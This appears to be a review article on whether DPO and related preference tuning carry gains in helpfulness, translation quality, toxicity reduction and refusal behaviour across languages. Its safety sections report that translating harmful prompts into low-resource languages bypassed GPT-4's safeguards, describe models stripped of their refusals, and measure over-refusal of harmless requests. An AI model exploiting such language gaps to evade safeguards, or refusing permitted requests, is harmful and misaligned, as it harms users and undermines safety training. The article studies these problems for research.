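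Direct Quality Optimization runs for five rounds. In each round, the researchers draw 8,000 English sentences and assign each to one of the five languages. For each sentence, they sample 64 translations from the current model and add the one it produces when it always picks the most likely next word. CometKiwi, a model trained on human ratings of translations, scores them all. The best translation becomes the chosen response, and a random one that scores at least slightly lower becomes the rejected response. The researchers then train the model on these pairs with DPO for eight epochs before starting the next round with new sentences.

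The table uses two measures that compare translations with human translations and were not used in training. BLEURT is a neural network's estimate of quality, multiplied here by 100, and BLEU counts matching sequences of words.

| Target languages | BLEURT before | BLEURT after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tuned | 72.3 | 73.8 | 34.5 | 35.3 |
| 25 untuned | 76.9 | 78.7 | 34.1 | 35.3 |
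| 11 of the untuned, unrelated to any tuned language | 75.5 | 77.5 | 31.2 | 32.5 |

The untuned languages gained slightly more than the tuned ones, and those unrelated to any tuned language gained most. Professional translators confirmed the improvement in two of the unrelated languages, using 100 passages in each. The weighted error score fell by 17% in Japanese and 21% in Lithuanian.

Some improvements were specific to one language. Latvian respells foreign names, so George Clooney becomes Džordžs Klūnijs. The original model did this only occasionally, while the tuned model did it almost every time. The tuning data covered five other languages, none of which could have taught the model Latvian spelling. The model must have learned the rule in earlier training but applied it inconsistently before tuning.

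Uhlig and colleagues had an easier problem than chatbot developers. The input to their model is always English, so only the output language changes, whereas a chatbot must also understand requests in the new language. Many translation faults, such as leaving out part of a sentence, are also the same in every language, but what counts as a helpful answer may vary more.

### Tuning on a model's own responses

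Zhang and colleagues mainly tested the other route, in which an English-trained reward model guides tuning in each language. They used two models that had already been through post-training, EuroLLM 9B and a 3-billion-parameter Aya model. They machine-translated 20,000 English prompts into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and each model wrote 64 responses to every prompt in every language. Their method, CROCO, then pairs the highest-scoring response with one about two standard deviations below the mean:

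$$y_c=\arg\max_{y} R(x,y), \qquad y_r=\arg\min_{y}\,\big|R(x,y)-(\mu_x-2\sigma_x)\big|$$

$R$ is the reward model's score, and $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 64 scores for prompt $x$. If the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 3, the rejected response is the one whose score is closest to −2. If the two lowest scores are −1.5 and −7, the response that scored −1.5 is used as the rejected one.

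When scores follow a normal distribution, only one or two of 64 responses fall below the target. The rule therefore picks a response near the bottom but avoids extreme failures, such as a page of gibberish. Working in English, Xiao and colleagues had found in 2025 that such a response makes a better contrast than the worst one.

Calibration between languages was not much of a problem here. For EuroLLM's responses, average scores differed by at most about 0.9 points between the seven languages, while scores within a language had a spread of about 6 points. Zhou and colleagues found much larger gaps, but across a wider range of languages.

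The researchers compared DPO on these pairs with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on the translated reference answers and one on each model's own highest-scoring responses. They tested the models on EuroEval, a collection of reading comprehension, knowledge and reasoning tests. The table gives the average change in score over the seven languages after training on all seven together.

| Model | Supervised, translated answers | Supervised, own best responses | DPO, own pairs |
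|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 9B | −6.3 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Aya 3B | −7.5 | −7.4 | +0.1 |

The largest drop after supervised fine-tuning was 11.3 points, for Aya in Italian. With DPO, neither model dropped by more than 1.3 points in any language, whether training used one language or all seven. Part of this difference may come from larger updates during supervised fine-tuning, which used a learning rate 40 times higher.

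DPO preserved the models' existing abilities but added little to them. For Aya, Zhang and colleagues count gains in 11 of 14 settings, but their results table shows only seven gains, none larger than 0.6 points. EuroLLM's average score rose by 0.5 points in Norwegian, 0.4 in Portuguese and 0.2 in Swedish, all languages absent from the tuning data, but its scores on individual tests changed by between −1.7 and +1.9 points. It is safer to conclude that tuning did no harm in these languages than that it helped.

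Gains were larger on open-ended prompts. The researchers used 498 prompts per language on coding, creative writing and mathematics, corrected the win rates for response length and counted ties as half a win. With Qwen3.6 as the judge, the tuned EuroLLM's win rate against the original ranged from 53.8% to 58.4% across languages, and the tuned Aya's from 55.5% to 66.3%. With Magistral Small as the judge, EuroLLM's range was 51.1% to 56.9%. Aya's fell to 47.4% to 54.9%, and the tuned model was behind the original in English and Danish and roughly level with it in Italian.

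Magistral is the less accurate judge on M-RewardBench, and random errors would pull the win rate of a model that had really improved towards 50%. They would not normally push it below 50%, but Aya's two losses are small enough to be due to chance. No people judged the answers. The gains are also small compared with the differences between models. According to the first judge, the original EuroLLM won only 10% to 17% of comparisons with Google's Gemma 3 12B, and tuning narrowed that gap by at most 4.9 points.

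All seven of these languages were in the tuning data. In a further test, the researchers tuned EuroLLM separately on Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, and each tuned model beat the original in the language it was tuned on. These results show that English judgements can guide tuning in other languages, including some with few resources, but not that better open-ended answers in one language lead to better ones in another.

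A comparison of English-only and in-language tuning comes closer to answering that question, though it used only the EuroEval tests. DPO on English pairs raised EuroLLM's scores in the other six languages by an average of 0.4 points, while DPO on pairs in the language itself raised them by about 0.9. In-language pairs did better in German, French, Italian and Dutch, and English pairs did better in Danish and Spanish. The higher average for in-language pairs came entirely from Italian, where the score on a single knowledge test rose by 9.4 points. Without Italian, the averages are 0.6 for English pairs and 0.3 for in-language pairs, so the comparison doesn't establish which is better.

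Zhang and colleagues also compared CROCO with two earlier multilingual methods, MAPO and implicit cross-lingual rewarding, by testing finished models that other groups had tuned from different base models. One of these models scored 10 points below the original EuroLLM in Spanish, but its base model could explain that gap as easily as the tuning method could.

### Does online training help?

Online training beat DPO on every set of prompts in Dang and colleagues' experiments, but Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from an online version of DPO on EuroLLM in Danish. Offline DPO improved the model's average score on seven Danish tests by about 0.6 points, while the online version's average stayed within 0.2 points of the original model's.

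The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because they measured different things. Dang and colleagues found an advantage for their online model in open-ended answers. On knowledge and mathematics tests, that model also scored slightly lower than their DPO model. The Danish experiment used only tests with fixed answers, so it could have missed a similar improvement in open-ended answers.

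The offline methods also differed. The Command models had written the DPO pairs for Aya 23, so switching to online training both let the policy learn from its own responses and kept those responses up to date as the policy changed. CROCO's offline pairs already come from the policy, so online training has less to add. Both results make sense if a policy benefits most from learning from its own responses.

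CROCO's own test of this idea is inconclusive. Training EuroLLM on pairs written by Aya 3B gave an average gain of 0.2 points over the seven languages, compared with 0.4 when it was trained on its own responses. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to which model wrote the responses, not to their quality. But the difference is small, and because Aya is the weaker model, the quality of the responses changed along with their source.

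Training settings may matter too. The online Danish run sampled 16 responses per prompt instead of 64 to save computing time. In the Aya 23 experiments, the KL penalty weight was 0.01 for the online runs and 0.5 for the DPO runs, and the online learning rate was ten times higher. The online policy was therefore freer to move away from the original model, which could explain both the larger gains and the later collapse.

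Zhang and colleagues blame the external reward model. They think a policy that keeps optimising against it amplifies its biases, whereas offline training uses its scores only once. That fits the deterioration of the run on 230,000 prompts. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the reward model in the Aya 23 experiments was also external and the shorter online runs did well. Zhang and colleagues call their result suggestive because it comes from one language and one online method.

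Uhlig and colleagues drew new samples between rounds of DPO and report that this improved results substantially. They used CometKiwi as an external scorer. The translations kept improving on other measures too, so the model was not just exploiting CometKiwi's errors.

In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) report native speakers' judgements from a Norwegian experiment. They took an 11-billion-parameter model with extensive Norwegian pre-training, gave it 1,000 English examples of good answers, and then trained it online on prompts translated into Norwegian. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and Mistral Nemo 12B graded them using an English reference answer. They trained a second copy of the model by supervised fine-tuning on machine translations of the reference answers.

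Five native speakers compared the fluency of the two models and preferred the online model in 67.5% of comparisons. The grading instructions did not mention fluency, and the judge's Norwegian was not very fluent. Samuel and colleagues argue that the model stayed fluent because it was never trained on translated text. The experiment did not include offline DPO on the model's own responses, so it supports training a model on its own responses but does not show that the training has to be online. It also measured only fluency, so it does not show whether the answers were helpful.

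### When a program checks the answer

The largest study of transfer between training languages, *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026), used puzzles with program-checked answers instead of preferences. The puzzles covered logic, arithmetic, geometry and similar subjects. The study trained nine open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with group relative policy optimisation. Each model had a separate run for each of 11 languages and one run on all of them together. Correct answers earned a further reward for following the required format and, in the main runs, for reasoning in English.

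The table shows how much accuracy rose, in percentage points averaged over the nine models, on new examples of the training tasks.

| Training language | Tested in French | Tested in Korean | Tested in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21.8 | 23.5 | 17.3 |
| French | 25.6 | 24.1 | 19.0 |
| Spanish | 24.6 | 25.4 | 18.6 |
| Russian | 23.3 | 26.3 | 18.9 |
| Telugu | 20.8 | 26.0 | 20.5 |
| Swahili | 19.3 | 20.4 | 32.2 |
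| All 11 | 23.2 | 26.6 | 20.7 |

Korean was not a training language, yet it improved as much as French did. English was often not the best language to train in. For Korean, training in English worked less well than training in any other language except Swahili. Transfer fell short mainly for Swahili, where training in Swahili itself brought 11.7 points more than training in the next-best language.

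These averages include models that had no post-training and could hardly do the tasks at first. On easy mathematics problems, for example, Qwen3 4B Base went from about 17% to 78%, and some of that rise probably came from learning to give an answer in a usable form. The post-trained version of Qwen3 4B is more like the models used in preference experiments. Its accuracy on the training tasks rose by an average of 4.5 to 10.1 points, depending on the training language.

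That model also shows how a good average can hide a severe loss. The table gives its average change across languages, in percentage points.

| Training language | Training tasks | Easy mathematics | Hard mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +8.5 | +0.5 | −4.2 |
| Russian | +8.5 | +0.8 | −27.9 |
| All 11 | +9.2 | +0.7 | −22.4 |

Training in Russian and in English looked equally good on the training tasks. But the Russian-trained model lost most of its ability on hard mathematics, which was not in the training data, with a drop of 36.2 points when the problems were in English. Training in 11 languages, including English, did little to prevent this loss. Qwen3 4B Base gained about 14 points on the same problems, perhaps because it had little ability to lose. Other post-trained Qwen3 models did worse on tasks with English content after training in Swahili or Telugu.

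Dobler and colleagues ran each combination once and used no KL penalty. A penalty might have limited the losses but could also have reduced the gains. DPO and RLHF normally include one, so the same collapse may be less likely in preference optimisation. Developers could still miss it if they test only the kinds of prompt they trained on.

A smaller experiment on mathematics resembles the step from one language to five in the Aya 23 runs. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 English problems and then added the same problems in one to seven other languages. The first added language brought a larger gain than later ones. However, each language also added training examples, whereas the English and five-language sets for Aya 23 were equal in size.

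Experiments with checkable answers avoid two difficulties of preference optimisation. The right answer to a sum is the same in Thai and German, so the reward is equally accurate in both languages, and the model has no difference in taste to learn. These experiments therefore show how far an improvement can spread when the training signal is reliable. They can't show how a flawed reward model would change the result, or whether a preferred tone or level of detail would spread in the same way.

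The models could also solve a problem in English whatever language it was written in. After training in a single language with the reward for English reasoning, they reasoned in English on about 90% of attempts in languages they had not trained on. Any improvement in English reasoning would then raise scores in every language. Chatbot users, however, judge the text of the answer, which has to be good in their own language.

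English reasoning does not account for all of the transfer. In other runs, Dobler and colleagues rewarded models for reasoning in the language of the prompt. When they trained Qwen3 1.7B Base on Telugu with this reward, its accuracy on the training tasks still rose by an average of 27.9 points across 14 languages, compared with 34.6 points when the reward favoured English.

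## Whether gains in safety carry over

Studies of safety disagree more sharply than studies of helpfulness. A 2024 experiment found that training on English preference pairs greatly reduced toxic output in 17 languages. Other research from the same period found that models trained to refuse harmful requests in English often answered the same requests in other languages.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. A toxicity test gives a model the beginning of a text, often an abusive one, and checks whether the model continues it with insults or threats. A refusal test gives the model a request, such as how to file a false insurance claim, and checks whether it helps. Toxicity lies in the wording of the output, but a harmful answer can be polite, so to refuse, a model must recognise what the user wants in the user's language.

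The task explains only part of the difference in results. The studies also differ in the amount of training data and in what the models had learned beforehand, and most safety scores count a refusal in the wrong language as a success.

### Toxic text

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) ran DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each with a non-toxic continuation as the chosen response and a toxic one as the rejected response. They gave the models about 1,000 prompts in each of 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of 20 tokens per prompt. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which an automatic classifier labelled at least one of the 25 continuations toxic. It also shows perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is according to another language model. Lower perplexity suggests more fluent writing.

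| Model | Toxic, before | Toxic, after | Perplexity, before | Perplexity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8 | 3.9 | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6 | 6.3 | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2 | 14.5 | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2 | 20.1 | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8 | 23.2 | 15.8 | 18.3 |

These percentages are high because a single toxic continuation out of 25 is enough to count. If every continuation were equally likely to be toxic, Llama 3's results would correspond to a drop from about 4% of continuations to 0.9%.

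All six models became less toxic but also less fluent, and some repeated themselves more. In Aya 23's continuations, the share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 78% to 66%. A higher learning rate removed more toxicity but also reduced fluency more. The models seem to have kept their other abilities, since BLOOM 7.1B's scores on three multiple-choice tests hardly changed in the four languages checked.

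The larger models improved less, but size may not be the reason, because Li and colleagues updated all the parameters of the two smallest models and under 2% of the parameters of the others. They attribute the transfer to neurons that respond to toxic content in several languages. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, and they suspect that the model's representations of these languages are less closely aligned with English.

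Some of the improvement may be a change of style that works in any language. In English and Spanish examples from the paper, the prompt is a violent threat inside a quotation. The original mGPT continues the threat, while the tuned version closes the quotation and goes on like a news report. A model can do this by avoiding certain kinds of words, without working out what anyone is asking for.

### Refusing harmful requests

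Early evidence on refusals came mainly from attacks on finished models. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies. In a 2023 test it covers, translating harmful prompts into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with below 15% for high-resource languages. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training data, so the test did not show what caused the gap.

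*The Language Barrier* (2024) describes a more controlled experiment in which English preference data was translated into other languages for supervised fine-tuning and for training reward models. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, safety improved mainly in languages that were well represented in pre-training, and gains in the rest were limited. A lack of safety data in the weaker languages can't fully explain this, because the experiment included translated data for them. According to the review, the main obstacle is uneven pre-training.

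Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, directly compared English and multilingual preference data. Their dataset, RefusEU, contains harmful requests in 12 European languages. Each request has a chosen response, which is always a refusal, and a rejected response, which usually complies. Language models wrote the requests and the responses. The researchers started from Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that other developers had modified to stop them refusing, then ran DPO on four selections of the data. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, on 1,400 test requests per language.

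| Training data | Pairs | 8B, all 12 languages | 70B, all 12 languages | 70B, six lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 59.4 | 67.9 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All languages except English | 31,779 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| All 12 languages (balanced) | 34,668 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

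The lower-resource languages are Czech, Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish, Slovak and Slovenian, all of which have much more text available than the languages in which GPT-4 failed most often.

Training on English pairs alone removed most of the harmful answers at both 8B and 70B. Krasnodębska and colleagues nevertheless conclude that English-only training is insufficient, and they call the balanced set the best at both sizes. It was clearly the best at 70B, where the model still answered 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak after English-only training, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after balanced training. But at 8B, the balanced set had the highest attack success rate of the four sets.

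The 70B result could also have a simpler explanation, the amount of data, since the balanced set contained 12 times as many pairs as the English one. The researchers did not train on an English set of 34,668 pairs, which would have shown whether the other languages mattered or only the amount of data.

In another experiment they did hold the amount of data constant, training the 8B model separately on 2,889 pairs in each language. The table gives attack success rates for some of these runs.

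| Training language | Tested in the same language | Tested in English | Tested in Latvian | Average over 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9 | 0.9 | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| French | 1.1 | 1.1 | 7.3 | 3.5 |
| German | 1.2 | 3.9 | 16.3 | 5.8 |
| Polish | 3.4 | 12.0 | 19.6 | 8.1 |
| Portuguese | 4.9 | 5.3 | 26.1 | 11.5 |
| Latvian | 8.1 | 35.0 | 8.1 | 20.8 |

English was the best single training language on average. Training on English left a rate of at most 6.2% in any language, with the highest in Latvian, while training on Latvian left a rate of 35.0% in English. For seven of the other 11 languages, including Latvian, English pairs worked better than the same number of pairs in the language being tested. The exceptions were German, French, Czech and Slovenian.

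Training in one language often helped in related languages. Training in Spanish gave a rate of 1.9% in Portuguese, and training in Portuguese gave 2.1% in Spanish, both far below the averages for those runs. However, training in English gave even lower rates in both languages.

The quality of the pairs varied by language. An auditor read machine translations of 100 pairs per language and judged 93 of the rejected responses dangerous in English, 63 each in French and Latvian, and 57 in German. When the rejected response is harmless, a model learns less from the pair about what to avoid. But French pairs transferred well and Latvian pairs transferred poorly, even though both had the same number of dangerous rejected responses, so differences in quality explain little of the pattern.

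Both Llama models had learned to refuse before other developers removed the behaviour, which limits what the experiment can show about teaching refusals for the first time. Training on a few thousand English pairs may mostly have restored behaviour that the models had already learned in several languages. The original 8B model had learned it unevenly, answering 0.6% of harmful requests in English and 34.6% in Latvian.

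### Refusals in the wrong language

The 8B model's low attack success rates came with a large fall in language consistency. The share of harmful requests it answered in the language of the prompt fell from about 91% before DPO to about 68% after either English-only or balanced training.

| Language of the request | Before DPO | After English-only DPO | After balanced DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 97.9 | 95.1 | 22.3 |
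| German | 88.1 | 44.6 | 56.9 |
| Polish | 91.1 | 75.9 | 79.6 |
| Slovak | 73.8 | 23.4 | 62.5 |
| Latvian | 82.4 | 53.2 | 65.7 |

Training on English refusals might understandably make a model refuse in English. The fall in French responses after balanced training is harder to explain, because that training set contained thousands of French refusals. The DPO loss may be the reason, since both responses in a French pair are in French and the pair therefore does not indicate whether a French response is better than an English one.

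Suppose a model responds to a French request with a French refusal 20% of the time, a harmful French answer 60% of the time and an English refusal 20% of the time. After training, these shares are 15%, 1% and 84%. If we treat each kind of reply as a single response and set $\beta = 0.1$, the reward margin rises from 0 to 0.38 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52. The loss falls even though French refusals become rarer, because the share of harmful French answers shrinks by a larger factor. Krasnodębska and colleagues did not test this explanation.

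The 8B model also got worse at harmless tasks in the six lower-resource languages. The researchers asked it to rephrase text, give opinions and write polite requests, and a larger model scored its answers for correctness from 1 to 5. The average in these languages fell from 2.05 before DPO to 1.71 with balanced training and to 1.14, close to the minimum, with English-only training. This decline didn't show up on a multiple-choice knowledge test, where average scores changed by at most 0.3 points. Some of the 8B model's apparent safety in these languages may therefore come from useless replies.

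The 70B model almost always replied in the right language, with its lowest rate, 86%, in Italian after balanced training. Its results are therefore better evidence about refusals in the user's own language, and English-only training also left the larger gap in this model. Its correctness on harmless tasks fell too, from 4.15 to 3.48 in the lower-resource languages after English-only training and to 3.31 after balanced training.

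OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b scored well on safety but poorly on language consistency. It answered fewer than 2% of harmful requests in each language tested, but almost always refused with the same English sentence. Only 1% of its replies to German requests were in German. Someone who writes about suicide in German and doesn't read English would get a refusal they can't understand.

Krasnodębska and colleagues also tested their 8B models on the toxicity prompts that Li and colleagues had used. The rate of harmful responses fell from 18.1% to 1.0% after English-only training and to 2.2% after balanced training. On a second toxicity benchmark, the rate was 3.0% after either kind of training. At this size, English-only training worked at least as well as balanced training on both toxicity and refusals. These results don't support the idea that toxicity gains transfer more easily, but they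 don't rule it out for the 70B model, which was not tested for toxicity.

### Harms that depend on local knowledge

Some requests are harmful in any country, such as asking how to hire a hitman. Others contain a slur or a historical reference that outsiders may not recognise. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) call these global and local harms. They paid native speakers of eight languages to write about 900 harmful prompts per language and to label each as global or local.

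The researchers tuned Aya 23 8B on six of the languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish). Another model wrote variations of 50 global and 50 local prompts per language. Two models answered them, and GPT-4 chose the better answer to create preference pairs. These safety pairs made up 15% of the training data, and the rest were general-purpose pairs. Because all six languages were in the training data, the experiment tests transfer between kinds of harm rather than to new languages.

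The table shows the percentage of harmful outputs, as judged by GPT-4, after supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses followed by DPO.

| Safety pairs in training | Local harms | Global harms |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | about 26 | about 36 |
| Global only | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Local only | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Both | 10.6 | 12.9 |

Training on either local or global harms reduced both. Local pairs worked best, even against global harms, and adding global pairs to them seemed to make the model less safe. Aakanksha and colleagues take this as evidence that what a model learns about one kind of harm helps with the other, and the first two rows of results support them. It's less clear why the combined set should do worse. With supervised fine-tuning only, the choice of pairs made little difference, with rates between 10.5% and 11.4% for local harms and between 11.0% and 12.7% for global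 ones. The advantage of local pairs may therefore be specific to one DPO run.

GPT-4 both labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so human checks are important. Native speakers rated many more outputs as harmful than GPT-4 did, but they ranked the training methods in the same order.

| Model | Harmful, according to GPT-4 | Harmful, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.8 | 56.7 |
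| Supervised fine-tuning | 11.2 | 25.6 |
| DPO only | 22.3 | 38.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 14.4 | 30.5 |

By either measure, supervised fine-tuning alone produced the safest model. Adding DPO improved general quality. On harmless open-ended prompts, the model trained with both stages had a win rate of 71% against the original, compared with 67.4% after supervised fine-tuning alone and 48% after DPO alone.

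### Supervised fine-tuning and languages left out

Safety gains from supervised fine-tuning do not always carry over to other languages. Wu and Brandao (2026), in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, fine-tuned small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models on safety data in English or in both English and Italian. Most of the models were less safe in Italian than in English. English-only fine-tuning sometimes brought no improvement in Italian and made some models worse. Adding Italian data did not reliably fix this, as the bilingual versions repeatedly did worse than other methods. Adding safety instructions to the prompt generally helped.

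These models had no preference tuning in the experiment, so the results are not direct evidence about DPO. But the results show that a model can perform poorly in a second language for reasons other than a lack of training data in that language.

A much larger experiment found strong transfer. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built MSafeTemp, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, from English seed prompts using machine translation and local names. They fine-tuned open models to refuse the harmful prompts and answer the harmless ones in 44 languages, mixing in general instruction data. They then trained each model with DPO on pairs of its own responses. They tested the models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that they had translated into 59 languages besides English. Sixteen of these languages were not in the safety training data. The table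 gives average attack success rates before and after both stages of training.

| Model | 43 trained languages, before | After | 16 held-out languages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3 | 2.8 | 15.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 2.1 |

The held-out languages ended up at most 1.2 points behind the trained ones. Several are closely related to languages in the training data. Bosnian, for example, is very similar to Croatian and Serbian. But this can't be the only reason the gap is small, because the rate for Apertus also fell from 13.7% to 1.7% in Basque, which has no known relatives.

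Results in some languages were again weaker than the averages. In Hausa, the rate for Apertus fell only from 11.1% to 6.9%. For Olmo, attack success in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though Amharic was one of the training languages. Olmo's Amharic may have been too poor at first for its answers to be harmful, and training may have made it more fluent without making it refuse.

Most of the improvement in safety came from the supervised stage, so this experiment does not show that preference optimisation alone transfers so well. The next table gives averages over all the non-English languages in HarmBench, including results on harmless prompts with similar wording.

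| Model and stage | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, original | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| Apertus 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 3.0 | 13.4 |
| Apertus 8B, then DPO | 1.4 | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, original | 21.5 | 2.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 4.3 | 28.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B, then DPO | 2.9 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 15.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 1.7 | 14.1 |
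| Llama 3.1 8B, then DPO | 2.0 | 5.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning made all three models refuse more harmless requests, and DPO reversed much of this. This fits the DPO data for Apertus, where about 53,000 of the 58,000 pairs were for harmless prompts, with a helpful answer as the chosen response and a refusal as the rejected one. The fine-tuned model rarely complied with harmful requests, so it produced few pairs for harmful prompts.

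The refusal rates for harmless prompts are probably overestimates. When safety experts reviewed a sample of the prompts in 11 languages, they agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, often because a softened prompt still seemed harmful. Training also lowered Llama's score on a school mathematics test from 84.0% to 68.5%.

The tests on harmless prompts also help in interpreting results for RefusEU, because its pairs always reward refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues ran a public RefusEU version of Llama 3.1 8B on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in English and nine other languages. The model answered almost none of the prompts in any language, including Bengali, Thai and Swahili, which were not in its training data. The original Llama answered 3.3% of the prompts in the nine other languages. The RefusEU version's low rate could reflect excellent transfer or a tendency to refuse everything.

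In MSafeTemp, replacing generic terms with the names of local groups, events or institutions made attacks less successful against most of the leading models tested. Yet when the rest of the wording stayed the same, only 40% to 45% of the requests that worked in at least one version, generic or localised, worked in both. Translated tests alone would therefore miss some failures that involve local names.

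### Current models

Neuwinger and colleagues also tested several current open models as released. The table shows attack success rates on the 200 original English requests in HarmBench and on translated variations of them, along with how often the models refused harmless prompts.

| Model | English | Translated | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
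| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |

Olmo answered none of the harmful requests in English but 13.7% of the translated ones, so an English-only test would not have revealed this weakness. Llama was more vulnerable in English. Qwen showed almost no gap between English and the other languages and refused few harmless prompts, which shows that a model can resist attacks in many languages without refusing indiscriminately. On a second set of requests, however, Qwen refused 17.0% of harmless prompts.

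The gaps between English and other languages are approximate because the translated requests also varied in wording and because a language model judged all the responses. Two other models judged a sample, and one model's ratings reversed the gap for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, making it more vulnerable in English.

Developers' reports may give only overall rates. In a 2026 summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and some of the lowest refusal rates on harmless requests among recent models. An overall rate, like an average over languages, can hide weak results in some languages. If 95% of the harmful test requests were in English, for example, a model that answered none of those but 20% of the rest would have an overall attack success rate of 1%.

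## Why training in one language changes behaviour in another

Training models on only English preference pairs made them less toxic in Korean. The leading explanation is that a multilingual model uses some of the same internal features to process different languages. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to something in the text, such as a topic or an insulting tone. If DPO on English text weakens a feature that produces insults, the model becomes less likely to produce insults in every language for which it uses that feature.

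### How languages come to share features

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, tracked how shared features formed during the pre-training of BLOOM, a family of open multilingual models. They took 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", and measured how well the activity of each neuron, a single unit of the network, predicted whether a sentence contained the concept. Early in training, neurons that predicted a concept in one language often predicted it poorly in another. By the end, how well a neuron predicted a concept was much more similar across languages. The researchers suggest that limited capacity pushes a model to store a concept once instead of once per language.

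Related languages and languages with the same script shared the most. Tamil, Kannada and two other Dravidian languages of southern India matched closely even though each has its own script, so spelling is not the only cause.

Languages share features most in the middle layers of the network. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) found that features were very similar across languages and that language-specific processing happened in the late layers, which produce the words. Anthropic saw a similar pattern when it asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages. The same features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time, and the model then answered in the language of the question. Larger models shared more features, so transfer may be stronger in today's leading systems than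 in the small models used in most experiments.

### How an English update reaches French

As a language model reads, it keeps a vector $x$ for each token (a word or part of a word), and every layer adds something to that vector. A feed-forward layer, one of the two main kinds of layer, adds this:

$$\text{FF}(x)=\sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j=f(k_j\cdot x)$$

Each neuron $j$ has a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The key determines when the neuron is active, because $f$ lets large positive inputs through and blocks most negative ones. The value determines what an active neuron adds, which might, for example, make insulting words more likely.

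Suppose one training step on an English token changes only the key. The gradient for a key is a multiple of the input vector, so the step changes the key by $-c\,x_{\text{en}}$, where $c$ depends on how much the neuron contributed to the loss. On a French token, the neuron's input then changes by

$$-c\,(x_{\text{en}}\cdot x_{\text{fr}}).$$

If the model's English and French vectors have equal length, the French change is the English change multiplied by the cosine similarity of the vectors. The French change is therefore 80% of the English change at a similarity of 0.8, and 10% at a similarity of 0.1. This is only a sketch, since real training takes many steps and changes every layer, but it shows why transfer should depend on how closely the model's vectors for a language resemble its vectors for English.

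### The toxic features of one small model

Li and colleagues looked for such features in mGPT, the 1.3-billion-parameter model that was least toxic after their English-only DPO. They first trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise toxic English comments from the model's final-layer vectors. The probe classified 94.3% of held-out comments correctly, but about 90% of the comments were harmless, so a classifier that always answered "harmless" would have scored about 90%. The AUC, the probability that a toxic comment scores higher than a harmless one, is a better measure, and it was 0.86 on a separate test set.

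The probe gives a direction in the model's vector space that corresponds to toxicity. Li and colleagues compared this direction with the value vectors of all 196,608 feed-forward neurons and kept the closest 100. Of these, 36 were active on average while the model continued toxic English prompts.

The search used only English, but the neurons it found were multilingual. One value vector promoted words connected with propaganda, corruption and politicians in English, Russian and German. Another promoted sexual terms and ordinary words for women and girls in about ten languages, so damping a "toxic" neuron may also affect harmless text.

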